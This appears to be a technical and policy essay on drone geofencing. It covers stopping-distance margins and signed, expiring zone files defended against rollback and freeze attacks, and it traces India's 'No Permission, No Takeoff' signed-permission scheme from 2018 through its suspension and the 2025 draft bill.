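Even a perfect inside-or-outside test comes too late if the vehicle first reacts at the line. The distance it needs has three parts.

- **Delay.** For a time t after the position fix, the vehicle continues at speed v and covers v × t.
- **Braking.** Slowing steadily at a rate a takes v / a seconds. The average speed over that time is v / 2, so the vehicle covers v² / (2a).
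- **Position error.** The vehicle may be closer to the line than its receiver shows, by an amount e.

Here e is the receiver's error in metres, not the rounding limit above. Adding the parts gives the margin:

d = v·t + v² / (2a) + e

A drone flying at 15 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 225 / 10 = 22.5 metres to stop. Adding a position error of 3 metres brings the margin to 25.5 metres before any allowance for delay. The last column of the table gives the share of the rectangular quarry's area where the drone can fly at full speed in any direction, with the margin applied to all four sides.

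| How the drone decides | Delay | Distance covered during the delay | Margin | Quarry left for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline check | 0.15 s | 2.25 m | 28 m | 78% |
| Online check, with 0.2 s for the server | 0.35 s | 5.25 m | 31 m | 76% |
| Online check, with no reply, abandoned after 2 s | 2.15 s | 32.25 m | 58 m | 57% |

Waiting for a prompt server reply adds only 3 metres to the stopping distance. If a heavy load or a tailwind reduces deceleration to 4 m/s², the braking distance grows by 5.6 metres. A reply that never comes adds the most distance, and a designer has to plan for it because the drone cannot know in advance which requests will fail. The drone could start braking while it waits, which avoids the extra distance but slows it down near the boundary whenever the network is slow. Or it could use its stored zones to decide when to stop, and contact the server only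 for newer data.

At 7.5 m/s the offline margin falls to about 10 metres, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. A two-second wait raises the margin to 25 metres, so for a slow vehicle most of the margin is distance travelled while waiting. If the system only warns a human pilot, the pilot's reaction time also adds to the margin. A one-second reaction at 15 m/s adds 15 metres.

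A drone whose power is cut keeps its forward speed as it falls. A fall from 30 metres takes about 2.5 seconds, so without wind or air resistance a drone at 15 m/s would travel 37 metres, compared with 22.5 metres if it braked. An independent device that relies on a power cut therefore has to act earlier than a working autopilot would.

### Measured delays

The 0.15 seconds in the offline example is achievable, but published systems have been slower. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 1,033 milliseconds. The satellite receiver accounted for 1,000 of these because it produced only one fix per second. Passing the fix to the onboard processor took 18 milliseconds, sending it to a ground station over Wi-Fi took 12, and checking the distance took 3.

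With that delay, the drone in the example would need a margin of 41 metres, more than with a fast server and receiver, so an offline check is not necessarily quick. If the receiver produced ten fixes per second, the total delay would fall to 133 milliseconds and the margin to about 27.5 metres. The 12-millisecond figure is for a direct Wi-Fi link with a range of about 1 km, and a server reached through a mobile network could take much longer.

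The next table converts delays from several studies into distance at 15 m/s. The delays come from different machines, so the distances show orders of magnitude and are not a ranking of products.

| Step | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying one Ed25519 signature | 0.027 ms | 0.4 mm |
| Verifying one ECDSA signature | 0.19 ms | 3 mm |
| Sending a position over local Wi-Fi | 12 ms | 18 cm |
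| Testing for a violation on a Raspberry Pi drone | 270 ms | 4 m |
| Safeguard's time step | 550 ms | 8 m |
| Waiting for a receiver that updates once a second | up to 1,000 ms | up to 15 m |

The signature times come from *Performance Analysis of Signing Algorithms and Integrity Enhancement Techniques for MAVLink* by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who timed several methods in PX4's software. Ed25519 and ECDSA are two widely used signature methods, and a third, Ed448, took 0.14 milliseconds. The listed set-up was an Ubuntu computer with a flight simulator, so the small chip in a real flight controller would probably be slower. Even if the chip took a hundred times as long, it would finish an Ed25519 check in under 3 milliseconds.

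Lee and colleagues also timed message authentication codes, which took about 1 microsecond, and recommended them for routine radio messages. These codes use the same secret to create and check a message. They suit a drone and its own ground station but would be a poor choice for zone files, because anyone who extracted the secret from one drone could forge files for every drone that shared it. Signatures avoid this problem because the drone holds only the public key.

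The flight controller runs a control loop that reads the sensors, calculates a response and adjusts the motors many times a second. The drone verifies the signature when it loads the fence, before the loop starts using it, so each pass repeats only the position and clock checks. Hashing a long list of zones takes longer than hashing a short message, but the drone does this on the ground, so the extra time doesn't add to t.

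The same applies to preparing the shapes. Vagal and colleagues' outlines took one to two seconds longer to generate than ordinary polygons, but the test in flight took about as long for both. If a new file arrives during a flight, a separate low-priority task can verify it and prepare its outlines while the loop keeps using the old corners, then swap in the new outlines between two position fixes.

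## From 2016: keeping stored data current without a connection

The delays in the previous section lasted about two seconds at most, but a stored file can be out of date for hours. The quarry drone, for example, could fly under version 7 until 16:00, six hours after the authority published version 8. Outdated data is the main weakness of offline checks, and a stronger signature would not fix it.

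Software developers had already faced the same problem. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) count an attack as successful if a computer installs, or keeps, anything other than the newest version. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, they compared 16 update systems and variants, including those of Firefox and several kinds of Linux. Most signed the software, but none used signed files to show that its information about updates was recent. Those that protected this information relied on a secure connection to a server. The paper's alternative, The Update Framework, puts evidence that the information is recent in the signed files.

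*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapted the framework for cars. Uptane later became a published standard, and *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls it the current industry standard for updating vehicles over the air. According to the Uptane standard, the design could also be applied to autonomous aerial vehicles. Both frameworks distribute software, so they need some adaptation to distribute zone files.

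### Replayed and withheld files

Two attacks on stored data need no forged signature. In a rollback attack, an attacker gives the device an older file than the one it has. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the same file after the issuer has published a newer one. The attacker on a software update is usually a stranger on the network, but with a geofence it may be the operator, who benefits from an old file whenever the new one closes an area. The operator can carry out a freeze attack by leaving the drone disconnected.

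The version record described in the first section stops a plain rollback, but it compares a new file only with files the vehicle has already accepted. Moran's early draft of a guide to firmware updates describes an attack on a device that has been offline for a long time, in which the attacker gives it a file newer than its own but older than the latest. A drone that last accepted version 3 would therefore accept version 6 even though version 8 was in force.

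An attacker with a stolen signing key can also block later files by signing one with a very high version number, which The Update Framework's *Security* calls a fast-forward attack. In Uptane, the vehicle recovers by deleting its stored copies of the affected files when the issuer replaces the keys, which also clears the version record.

Implementers have made mistakes with these checks. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, lists a version of The Update Framework in Go that checked for rollback incorrectly, so a remote attacker could force older software onto its users. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback because the car did not check properly during installation. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues have since described formally verifying Uptane's security properties against a set of threats, and *Towards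 a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) cites a proof of Uptane 2.0 by Boureanu. A proof about the design doesn't rule out implementation errors like the one in the Go code.

A device can't detect a freeze from its version record, because no new file arrives to compare. The only sign is elapsed time, so both frameworks put an expiry date on every signed file. The Update Framework's general principle is that trust should expire unless someone renews it. A device under attack may be unable to update, but it should at least be able to detect that updates may exist.

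### How long a file should last

Suppose a drone stores a newly signed zone file that is valid for 24 hours and then loses its link. If the authority announces a closure one hour later, the drone can miss it for the remaining 23 hours. With a one-hour file, the drone can miss a closure for at most an hour, but a two-hour outage lasts longer than the file, and a drone that requires a valid file then has to stay on the ground.

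The validity period matters much less while the link works. Let L be the validity period, counted from signing, and let r be the interval at which a connected vehicle collects a newly signed file. The vehicle is then never more than r behind the issuer. If the link fails, the vehicle can keep operating until its file expires, which takes between L − r and L, and it may miss a closure for up to L. The table uses r = 10 minutes.

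| Validity (L) | Longest time a disconnected vehicle can miss a closure | Longest outage it can always outlast | Time grounded by a two-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50 minutes | 60 to 70 minutes |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours 50 minutes | None |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 23 hours 50 minutes | None |
| 7 days | 7 days | 6 days 23 hours 50 minutes | None |

How much this gap matters depends on how early the authority announces a closure. If it publishes the closure at least L before the start, every file signed before the announcement will have expired by the time the closure starts, so any vehicle with a valid file will have the closure. A 24-hour file is good enough for a football match or for blasting announced two days ahead, provided the file can hold zones with future start times. Permanent zones, such as the area around an airport, rarely change, and the authority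 can usually give weeks of notice, so a file of them could reasonably last a month.

If a fire closes an area without notice, a vehicle that is already offline with a valid file will miss the closure. A shorter validity period only reduces how long the vehicle goes without the update. For a small drone, flight time also limits the delay. If it collects a new file just before a 25-minute flight, the file will be at most about 25 minutes out of date when the drone lands. A car that drives all day has no such limit. When minutes matter, the vehicle needs a message during the trip, from a server or a local broadcast.

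An issuer could put the three kinds of zone in separate files valid for, say, a month, a day and an hour. A vehicle that lost its link would then still have valid airport zones after its hourly file expired. The designer would have to decide whether the vehicle could keep moving without a current one.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls frequent re-signing, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of the framework and the threat it addresses "pretty narrow". This objection is reasonable for software, since many updates can wait a day without harm, but weaker for zones, because the newest file may be the only place where a closure appears. However, with heartbeats, every vehicle's file will eventually expire if the issuer's signing machine stops.

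### Separate keys for separate jobs

A file that is valid for an hour needs a new signature at least once an hour, day and night, which in practice means automatic signing. The signing machine holds a private key and has to send its output to a network, so an intruder may be able to reach it. Samuel and colleagues therefore define four roles, each with its own keys, and limit what each key can sign.

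| Role | What it signs | Suggested life of the signed file | What a thief can do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | A year or more | Replace every other key, and so forge anything |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that devices install | Roughly the time until new files are due | Nothing immediately |
| Release, later called snapshot | The current version of the other signed lists | Slightly longer than the time between expected changes | Nothing immediately |
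| Timestamp | A pointer to the latest release file | A day or two in a system that copies its files daily | Hide new files until another role's file expires |

To forge an update without the root keys, a thief needs the targets, release and timestamp keys together. An aviation authority could divide its signing work similarly. It could keep the root keys in a safe and have a few officials sign the map of permanent zones. Every ten minutes, a server could sign a notice of a few hundred bytes containing the map's current version number and hash. A vehicle with a poor link could then confirm that its stored map was current without downloading it again. An intruder on that server could keep certifying an old map until it expired but could not remove an airport from it.

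Uptane also divides the work between two servers. The Director repository answers each car individually and signs automatically with online keys. The Image repository holds the approved software, and people sign its main lists with keys kept offline. The car's main computer installs a file only if the two sources agree. For geofences, an authority could instead let the online source add restrictions to the offline map but never remove any. Someone who stole the online key could then falsely close airspace, but could not open an airport to drones.

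An issuer can also require several signatures on one file. Uptane's best-practices guide suggests five of eight keys for the root role and three of four for the targets role in the Image repository. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least three of four keys is about 1 in 250,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. Thresholds also protect against loss. If each key has a 1% chance of going missing in a year, an issuer that needs three of four keys has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing the ability to sign, compared with 1 in 100 for an issuer with one key. These figures depend on keeping the keys apart. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together offer no more security than a single key.

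If a thief gets a key, the issuer has to withdraw it, and the replacement needs to come from somebody the devices already trust. In August 2008 an intruder got into the server where Fedora, a version of Linux, signed its software. Fedora sent out a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might also have had. Uptane avoids this problem for its non-root keys by having the root role replace them. A new root list needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. A vehicle that has missed several lists collects them in order and checks the expiry date only on the last, so a drone could catch up by cable after two years in storage.

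The drone keeps trusting the stolen key until it catches up. The Uptane standard notes that vehicles can miss key changes during long periods offline. An end date on the root list limits the damage without any connection. If the list is valid for a year, an offline vehicle will stop trusting the keys on it no more than a year after the list was signed. A bare pinned key, like the quarry drone's, has no end date.

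Uptane lets a car's weakest computers check one signature and skip the root list, so they cannot securely replace a key over the air. If a key is stolen, the guide recommends that owners take their cars to a dealer for a manual update. India's flight-permission scheme, covered in the next section, needed its own way of changing keys.

### The vehicle's clock

An end date works only if the vehicle has the right time. If its clock is slow, it will accept expired files, and if its clock is fast, it will reject valid ones. Kuppusamy and colleagues point out that the computers in a car, unlike desktops and servers, typically lack reliable clocks. They add a time server, which works as follows:

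1. Each computer in the car generates a random number and passes it to the main computer, which forwards it to the time server.
2. The server signs the current time together with that number.
3. The car checks the signature and the number. A recorded reply from last week contains the wrong number, so the car rejects it.
4. The car uses the new time to check the end dates on its files.

This check needs a connection, but only occasionally, for instance once each time somebody starts the car. Between checks, the vehicle can use the last signed time as a lower limit, since the true time can't be earlier. In *RFC 9124*, the finished version of Moran's guide, Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz say that a secure local clock must above all never go backwards, even after a power loss or firmware update.

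That rule does not catch every false time. Suppose the drone's last signed time is 07:50, its permission ended at 16:00, and the true time is 17:00. If somebody sends a false satellite signal that gives the time as 15:00, the drone accepts it because it is later than 07:50, and treats its permission as valid. Uptane's guide advises against using GPS as a secure time source for this reason, but a drone in a remote valley may have no other source.

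A separate clock with its own battery would expose the false signal. If its crystal is off by 20 parts per million, it drifts by less than two seconds a day, so a two-hour difference would be obvious. The clock must be in protected hardware so that the operator can't reset it.

Anyone who stole the time server's signing key could send vehicles a date far in the future, making every stored file appear to have expired. Since the vehicles reject earlier times, the files would still appear expired after the correct time arrived. Uptane therefore resets the clock when the issuer replaces the time server's key.

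RFC 9124 makes end dates optional and recommends them only where the device has a secure source of time. It also suggests showing the end date to the user, who normally knows the current date. Relying on the user suits a household device better than a geofence, where the user may want the old file to keep working. If a manufacturer stops issuing updates, the RFC recommends that the last valid firmware have no end date.

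An expired file also has milder consequences for software updates than for geofences. When Uptane's checks fail, the car skips the update and keeps running its current software. When a zone file expires, the harder question is whether the vehicle can move at all.

### What happens when a check fails

The table compares an offline check using signed files with an online check that queries a server for each decision. The last two columns show what happens if the designer chooses fail-closed or fail-open.

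| Failure | Offline check | Online check | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Works until the stored file expires | Fails at the next decision | A parked vehicle stays put. A drone in the air hovers, lands or returns, and a car may stop in traffic | The vehicle carries on and may enter a new closure |
| Server outage | Works until the files expire, then fails across the fleet | Fails for every vehicle at once | The whole fleet stops, with drones landing wherever they are and cars blocking several roads | The whole fleet carries on, without any limits if the zones exist only on the server |
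| Outdated file | Passes until the end date | Passes if the server's data are old, but one correction there reaches every vehicle | Once the file expires, the vehicle stops, in mid-air or in traffic if it is already moving, even if no zone has changed | The vehicle uses the old zones and misses new ones |
| Wrong clock | A slow clock passes expired files, and a fast one rejects valid files | The server's clock decides, although a wrong vehicle clock can prevent a secure connection | A fast clock stops a legal trip, possibly in mid-air or in traffic. A slow clock triggers nothing | The vehicle carries on in both cases |
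| Stolen signing key | Forged files pass until the vehicle gets a new key list or the old list expires | Forged answers pass until the vehicle stops trusting the key | Gives no protection while forgeries pass. After the issuer withdraws the key, vehicles stop until they have newly signed files | Gives no protection, and the vehicle carries on after the withdrawal too |
| Error in the zone data | Passes, and the correction waits for the next file | Passes, and the correction arrives with the next request | A missing zone triggers nothing. If a plausibility test rejects the file, the vehicle stops | A missing zone triggers nothing. If a plausibility test rejects the file, the vehicle carries on without it |

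In the last two rows, the choice between fail-closed and fail-open makes no difference if the bad data pass the check, because the choice applies only when the vehicle detects a problem. A fail-closed vehicle can still enter a closed area if its file is wrong.

Stopping a moving vehicle is not always safe. A drone that hovers while it waits for a server drains its battery and then has to land, possibly on a road or in a river. A car that stops in its lane can cause a collision or block an ambulance. The designer therefore has to choose a specific response that the vehicle can carry out without a connection, such as returning by a stored route or driving to the next parking place.

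Many of these stops are avoidable. Before departure, the vehicle can compare the time left on its file with the length of the trip. For a 25-minute flight with a 10-minute reserve, a drone would not take off with less than 35 minutes left on its file. An issuer can also give a file two end times, so that after the first the vehicle may finish a trip but not start one, and after the second it must stop as safely as it can. Spreading out end times across the fleet also helps, because a server outage at midnight would be much worse if every file ended then.

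An expired list of keep-out zones is still useful because most of the airports on it will not have moved. A vehicle that has to keep going should continue to avoid them. If the software deletes the list when it expires, the vehicle loses its protection against entering zones that have not changed.

### Approval online, flight offline

Many practical designs combine the two kinds of check. DJI's custom licence, which the operator downloads before travelling, is an early example. Lamprecht's 2026 draft, *Disconnected and Austere Operations*, describes a more elaborate one called ATOMx, planned by the American drone company DroneUp. The draft presents the company's own design and reports no test results.

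In ATOMx, the server always issues the approval online. It checks the pilot, the aircraft, the airspace and any conflicting flights, then signs a file that the draft calls an offline capsule. The capsule contains the permitted area, height band and time window, the certificates that identify the aircraft, and a reference to a list of withdrawn credentials. It is about 2.3 to 5.8 kilobytes, including about 1.5 kilobytes of certificates. It usually reaches the drone through the pilot's phone and the drone's controller, but a cable also works.

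A protected chip on the drone holds the company's root public key. It verifies the capsule's signature and compares the aircraft serial number in the capsule with its own. If the signature, the serial number or the time window is wrong, the drone is not authorised to fly.

The chip also stores the last signed time from the server. During the flight, the drone uses the later of that time and the satellite time, and compares satellite time with a counter that only goes up. If the time jumps suddenly, the drone broadcasts a warning that its clock may be wrong. After the flight, it uploads signed logs, and the server checks them for expired capsules, inconsistent times and tracks that don't match data from other sensors. These checks can identify a violation only after it has happened.

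The draft allows approvals for a single flight, for several hours or days, for a future date, or for long-running work such as power-line patrols. An approval for a future date can have a short time window and still rely on old data. If it is issued on Monday for a one-hour flight on Friday, its data are four days old at take-off. The drone can collect the latest list of withdrawn credentials whenever it connects, so connecting on Friday morning narrows the gap, but a closure announced later that morning could still be missing from the capsule.

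DroneUp has not decided how old the last signed time may be before the drone treats its clock as unreliable or refuses to sign its broadcasts. According to the draft, the company must decide this before it can build the feature. A short limit would cause trouble for crews who spend a week out of contact, while a long one would give someone faking a satellite signal more time to use an expired permission.

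## 2018 to 2021: India's signed flight permissions

DroneUp's capsule is still a draft, but India wrote much the same idea into its drone rules eight years earlier, under the name "No Permission, No Takeoff" (NPNT). India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), issued the rules on 27 August 2018, and they took effect on 1 December. Under DGCA's *Requirements for Operation of Civil Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* (2018), operators had to get permission through Digital Sky, an online government platform, before flying. The only exemption was for drones of up to 250 grams flown below 15 metres in uncontrolled airspace or on enclosed premises.

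A rule like this normally relies on pilots to obey it. Under NPNT, Digital Sky would sign each permission, and the drone would verify the signature offline and keep its motors off unless the signature was valid. DGCA put the technical details in its separate *RPAS Guidance Manual*.

### The permission artefact

DGCA called the signed file a permission artefact. Each one authorises one drone to fly in one area during one period. The file uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a name. The values below come from a sample in *NPNT Test Tool*, a guide that the Quality Council of India (QCI) produced for people who tested drones for certification.

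| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permission number | A 36-character identifier | The flight log repeats it, which ties each flight to a permission |
| Drone number | "abcd" | The identifier that the manufacturer gave the drone |
| Registration number | Uv9iQwu | The number that the drone receives when its owner registers it |
| Operator number | A 36-character identifier | The business that will fly it |
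| Take-offs allowed | 10 | The total for this permission |
| Ceiling | 200 feet | The greatest height allowed |
| Start | 18 July 2021, 19:23:02 UTC | No take-off before this |
| End | 19 July 2021, 03:23:02 UTC | The flight must be over by this time |
| Polygon | Five points, the last the same as the first | A four-sided keep-in zone |
| Signature | RSA, over a hash of the file | Covers every field above |

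The polygon encloses a plot of about 135 by 95 metres near Mumbai. Most of the fields match those of the quarry permission in the first section, but the artefact has no version number, and the test format leaves a field named "ttl" (probably "time to live") empty. Once a permission is on a drone, only its end time and take-off limit can stop it from working. To apply the take-off limit, the drone has to keep a count of take-offs that survives when it is switched off.

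The units and time zones are easy to mix up. The ceiling is in feet, but the flight log records height in metres, so a program that compared them without converting would let this drone climb to 200 metres. The guide also gives permission times in UTC and log times in Indian time, which is five and a half hours ahead. Test permissions last three hours, so a drone that compared these times without converting would reject every one.

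### Verifying the signature

The drone checks the artefact in a component called the registered flight module. A signature over XML takes more steps than one over a plain file:

1. The module sets aside the signature block, because a signature cannot cover itself.
2. It rewrites the rest in a standard form. Two XML files can hold the same data with the labels in a different order, and their hashes would differ.
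3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the result and compares it with the hash stored in the signature block.
4. It verifies the RSA signature over the part of the block that contains the stored hash.

The module needs both comparisons. Without step 4, a forger could enlarge the polygon and store a new hash to match. Without step 3, the forger could change the polygon and leave the old hash and signature in place.

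RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, relies on arithmetic with remainders. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. To sign a hash m, the issuer raises it to the power d, divides by n and keeps the remainder s. The receiver raises s to the power e, divides by n and should get m back:

s = m^d mod n, and m = s^e mod n

With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The receiver computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the signature verifies. If someone altered the file and its hash became 5, the signature would still give 4 and the check would fail. Anyone can find d here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. The n in the guide's sample certificate has 617 digits, and no known method can factor a number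 that size on an ordinary computer in a useful time.

The permission includes that certificate, but a module that used the public key in the file would accept a permission from anyone who signed it and attached their own certificate. The manual therefore requires the manufacturer to build Digital Sky's public key into the drone's firmware as a pinned key, and the module verifies permissions against that key.

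The module must do this at every power-up, before the motors can start. A pilot who changes the battery in a valley without phone coverage can take off again, because the file, the key and the position are all on the drone. Some DJI models, by contrast, lose an unlock when they restart. The Indian design is fail-closed before take-off, so a drone without a valid permission stays on the ground.

### What the module does not control

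The module gets the time from its host, the rest of the drone's computer system, so an operator who alters the host software can set the clock back and keep flying on an expired permission.

Changing the pinned key takes a firmware update, so if somebody stole Digital Sky's private key, every manufacturer would have to release new firmware and every owner would have to install it.

The module checks that the permission is genuine and matches the drone, the time and the place. The manual makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping the drone inside the polygon, so a drone with a working module could still leave the permitted area if its autopilot didn't enforce the boundary. In NASA's Safeguard, the device that checked the boundary could also cut the drone's power.

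The drone signs its flight logs with its own private key, and the manual allows two levels of protection for that key. At the lower level, ordinary software holds the key, so an owner who takes control of that software could copy the key and sign fake logs. At the higher level, the key stays in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the drone's ordinary software cannot read or alter, though attackers have broken into some of these environments.

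### Signed and linked flight logs

After each flight the drone writes a log containing the permission number, a list of entries and its own signature. Each entry records a take-off, landing, geofence breach or time breach, with the time, latitude, longitude and height. During a breach the drone must add an entry at least once a second.

A flight without a breach produces a very short log. One of QCI's sample logs covers a flight of about two minutes in two entries, for take-off and landing. Such logs protect the operator's privacy and take up little space. But nobody can reconstruct the route from them, so an investigator has to rely on the drone's own geofence check to establish that it never left the polygon.

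Each log also stores the hash of the one before it. Suppose a drone makes flights A, B and C, and the operator deletes the log of B to hide a breach. The log of C contains the hash of B's log, which doesn't match A's, so the gap is visible. If the operator instead deletes the log of C, the most recent flight, nothing looks wrong until the drone flies again. The authority would still know that it had issued a permission for C, but it couldn't tell whether the permission had been used.

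The guide's sample logs do not follow this rule. They store the previous log's 344-character signature in the field meant for its hash. The guide's sample error report shows the test tool rejecting such a value because the tool requires a 64-character hash. Either value would link the logs, but a manufacturer who copied the samples would fail the test.

Operators had three days to submit their logs. The permission can work offline for as long as it is valid, but a survey team that spends a week in the mountains without a connection could miss the deadline for its first flights. As with DroneUp's uploads, the authority learns of a breach only afterwards.

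### The certification test

The tester first gives QCI's web tool the drone's number, its public key and the corners of the test site, and the tool generates a set of permissions. The tester types a temporary registration number and operator number into the drone by hand, so two of the three identifiers in the artefact are values that a user can change. Only the manufacturer's drone number ties the artefact to one machine.

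On the ground, the guide lists seven cases. Six are faulty or mismatched, and the drone must refuse to start and report the right reason:

- an invalid signature
- the wrong drone number
- the wrong registration number
- the wrong operator number
- a time window that does not include the present
- an area that does not include the drone's position

In the seventh case the permission is valid and the motors must start.

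However, each run supplies only six ground files, one of them valid, so at least one fault goes untested. If the tool picks five different faults at random, one run in six omits the invalid signature, and a drone that never checks signatures could pass that run. The ground tests also don't cover a drone that has used up its take-offs. The tool tests the time fault by supplying a permission with the wrong window, without changing the drone's clock, so the test cannot show whether the host can be made to report a false time.

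The tool signs the test files with its own key, so a drone under test must trust that key. The manufacturer has to remove the key before selling the drone, as with PX4's test key.

The pilot then makes four flights, all under a valid permission. Two are consecutive flights without a breach, and the tool checks that the second log contains the hash of the first. On another flight, the pilot crosses the fence and comes back. For the last flight, the guide recommends taking off five to ten minutes before the permission ends and staying in the air past the end time. The tester uploads the logs, and the tool verifies their signatures and looks for the expected entries.

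The guide's sample log of a fence breach comes from a flight on 8 July 2021 and has 15 breach entries, one second apart. The distances in this table are calculated from the logged longitudes.

| Seconds after take-off | Entry | Height | Distance west of the take-off point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take-off | −0.2 m | 0 m |
| 98 | First breach entry | 59.5 m | 11 m |
| 101 | Fourth breach entry, the furthest out | 59.3 m | 17 m |
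| 112 | Fifteenth and last breach entry | 59.3 m | 10 m |
| 204 | Landing | 0.9 m | 1 m |

If the fence was the polygon in the sample permission, the drone took off about 8 metres inside its western edge and flew about 8 metres past it. The drone logged once a second that it was outside, but it stayed at the same height and kept flying until it came back inside. The log has no entry for an automatic landing or return.

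The test requires the drone to cross the fence, because a log without breach entries fails. A drone that stops at the fence could pass only if someone first switched that function off. The four flights therefore show that the drone reports a breach truthfully, but not whether it can prevent one, which the manual had assigned to the manufacturer.

The log of the overtime flight contains seven time-breach entries, one second apart, and then nothing for the last 58 seconds of the flight. An expired permission does not become valid again, so under the once-a-second rule the entries should have continued until landing.

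### From the first compliant flight to the August 2021 rules

The rules took effect in December 2018, but compliant drones took much longer to arrive. In July 2020, 19 months later, Ishwar reported in *No-permission, no-takeoff policy* that Quidich Innovation Labs and the drone maker Asteria Aerospace had completed the first compliant flight, in Tumakuru in southern India.

Approved flying sites also opened slowly. In May 2021 the government approved 166 more sites for compliant drones, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *बढ़ावा : 166 अतिरिक्त हरित क्षेत्र में ड्रोन उड़ाने की मंजूरी*. The country previously had 66.

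Meanwhile, the ministry published a draft of new rules in June 2020 and, after almost ten months of consultation, issued the Unmanned Aircraft System Rules in March 2021, as Ikigai Law's *The Unmanned Aircraft System Rules, 2021* (2021) recounts. The official text, which DGCA hosts, defines an "authorised" owner, operator and trader, so a person needed the state's approval even to own, lease or deal in drones.

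The March rules lasted about five months. The Ministry of Civil Aviation published a draft of their replacement, *Draft Drone Rules, 2021* (2021), in mid-July, days after the flights in QCI's sample logs. According to Punekar News' *Draft Drone Rules, 2021 released for public consultation* (2021), the draft cut the number of forms from 25 to 6 and abolished many approvals, including the operator permit, import clearance and the certificate of maintenance. It also postponed NPNT.

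The government issued the final Drone Rules on 25 August 2021. PHDCCI's *Ministry of Civil Aviation notifies liberalised Drone Rules 2021* (2021), a chamber of commerce's copy of the ministry's summary, lists NPNT, real-time tracking beacons and geofencing as features "to be notified in future". The rules allow the government to make any of them compulsory by publishing a notice, giving drone owners six months to comply. Until it does so, the law does not require a drone to check a permission. The law firm Khaitan & Co's *The Drone Rules 2021* (2021) also describes the provision as a way to require these features later.

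### Objections and replies

The industry complained most about the number of requirements. Under the 2018 rules, a company with a 5-kilogram drone needed approval for its radio equipment, a registration number and an operator permit, for which it had to apply at least seven working days ahead. For each flight, it then had to get permission from Digital Sky, file a flight plan 24 hours ahead, get clearance from air traffic control and the air force, and write to the local police. The signed permission replaced none of the other steps, so the operator still had to deal with several offices before each flight.

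The 2018 rules also required satellite positioning, an automatic return or termination function, strobe lights, a radio tag and SIM card, a fire-resistant plate and a flight recorder. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates wrote in 2021 that the many safety features that earlier regimes required for all types of drone had worried the industry. Small manufacturers had to build the module, manage its keys and pass the test for a market with 66 legal sites.

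Supporters argued that having the drone do the checking would curb flying without permission. Neel Mehta, a co-founder of Asteria, told Ishwar that this was the essential reason for the scheme, and that drones had immense uses in inspection, surveying and security. His company had built a compliant drone, so it also stood to gain from the requirement. On the delays, the government could point to the approved sites, where an operator only had to enter the time and place of a flight in the portal or app. Permission at those sites followed automatically, so it acknowledged the operator's notification rather than recording a decision about the flight.

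The August rules took the opposite approach. PIB, the government's press office, describes them as resting on "trust, self-certification and non-intrusive monitoring". The two approaches reflect different assumptions about how many pilots would break the rules if their drones let them, and India never collected the evidence to settle that because so few compliant drones flew. The industry objected mostly to the approvals, the equipment and the limits on where drones could fly, so a scheme with the same signed file, fewer forms and more open airspace might have met much less resistance. The government dropped the signed-file requirement before anyone could try this.

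### The position in 2026

Five years after the August rules, the government still seems not to have issued the scheme's notice. In July 2026 Murlidhar Mohol, the junior minister for civil aviation, described the current framework in a written reply to Parliament. He cited the 2021 rules, their amendments of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and 169 certified drone models, according to The Tribune's *Centre counts drone reforms, says 49,000 remote pilots trained till July 15* (2026). The article does not mention NPNT.

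Digital Sky is still used to map airspace and handle permission requests. It divides low airspace into green, yellow and red zones. Green zones need no prior permission and cover nearly 90% of the country's airspace, according to NDTV's *Parliament Data Reveals Madhya Pradesh, Chhattisgarh Lag In Drone Adoption* (February 2026). In a yellow zone the pilot requests permission through the platform, and in a red zone only the government can grant it.

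Responsibility for checking has therefore moved from the drone to the pilot. NDTV's *Drones Are Everywhere Now* (2026) advises pilots to look at the Digital Sky map before every flight, because zones change during elections, cricket matches and official visits. The pilot needs a connection to check the map, and the drone can still take off if the pilot forgets or has no signal.

Some public advice is out of date. In October 2025 ABP Live's *Want To Fly A Drone in India* still told readers that drones could not fly without clearance through an NPNT app, which every pilot had to install. A reader who believed this would expect the drone to block an illegal flight, and relying on that near an airbase is risky.

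On 16 September 2025 the Ministry of Civil Aviation published a draft law, *The Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025*, that could bring the requirement back. Clause 8 would ban making, selling or flying a drone without the "mandatory safety and security features" that the government prescribes, unless it grants an exemption. The Bill defines security features broadly, as devices or software that make a drone conspicuous and "ensure authorized manipulation" of it. A signed permission check could fit that definition, but the clause doesn't specify a technology.

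Clause 8 would also forbid anyone to modify, tamper with or impair these features. The owner has access to the module's weak points, such as the host's clock. The ban would let the authorities bring charges if a log or an inspection revealed that the clock had been changed, though it wouldn't make the clock harder to change.

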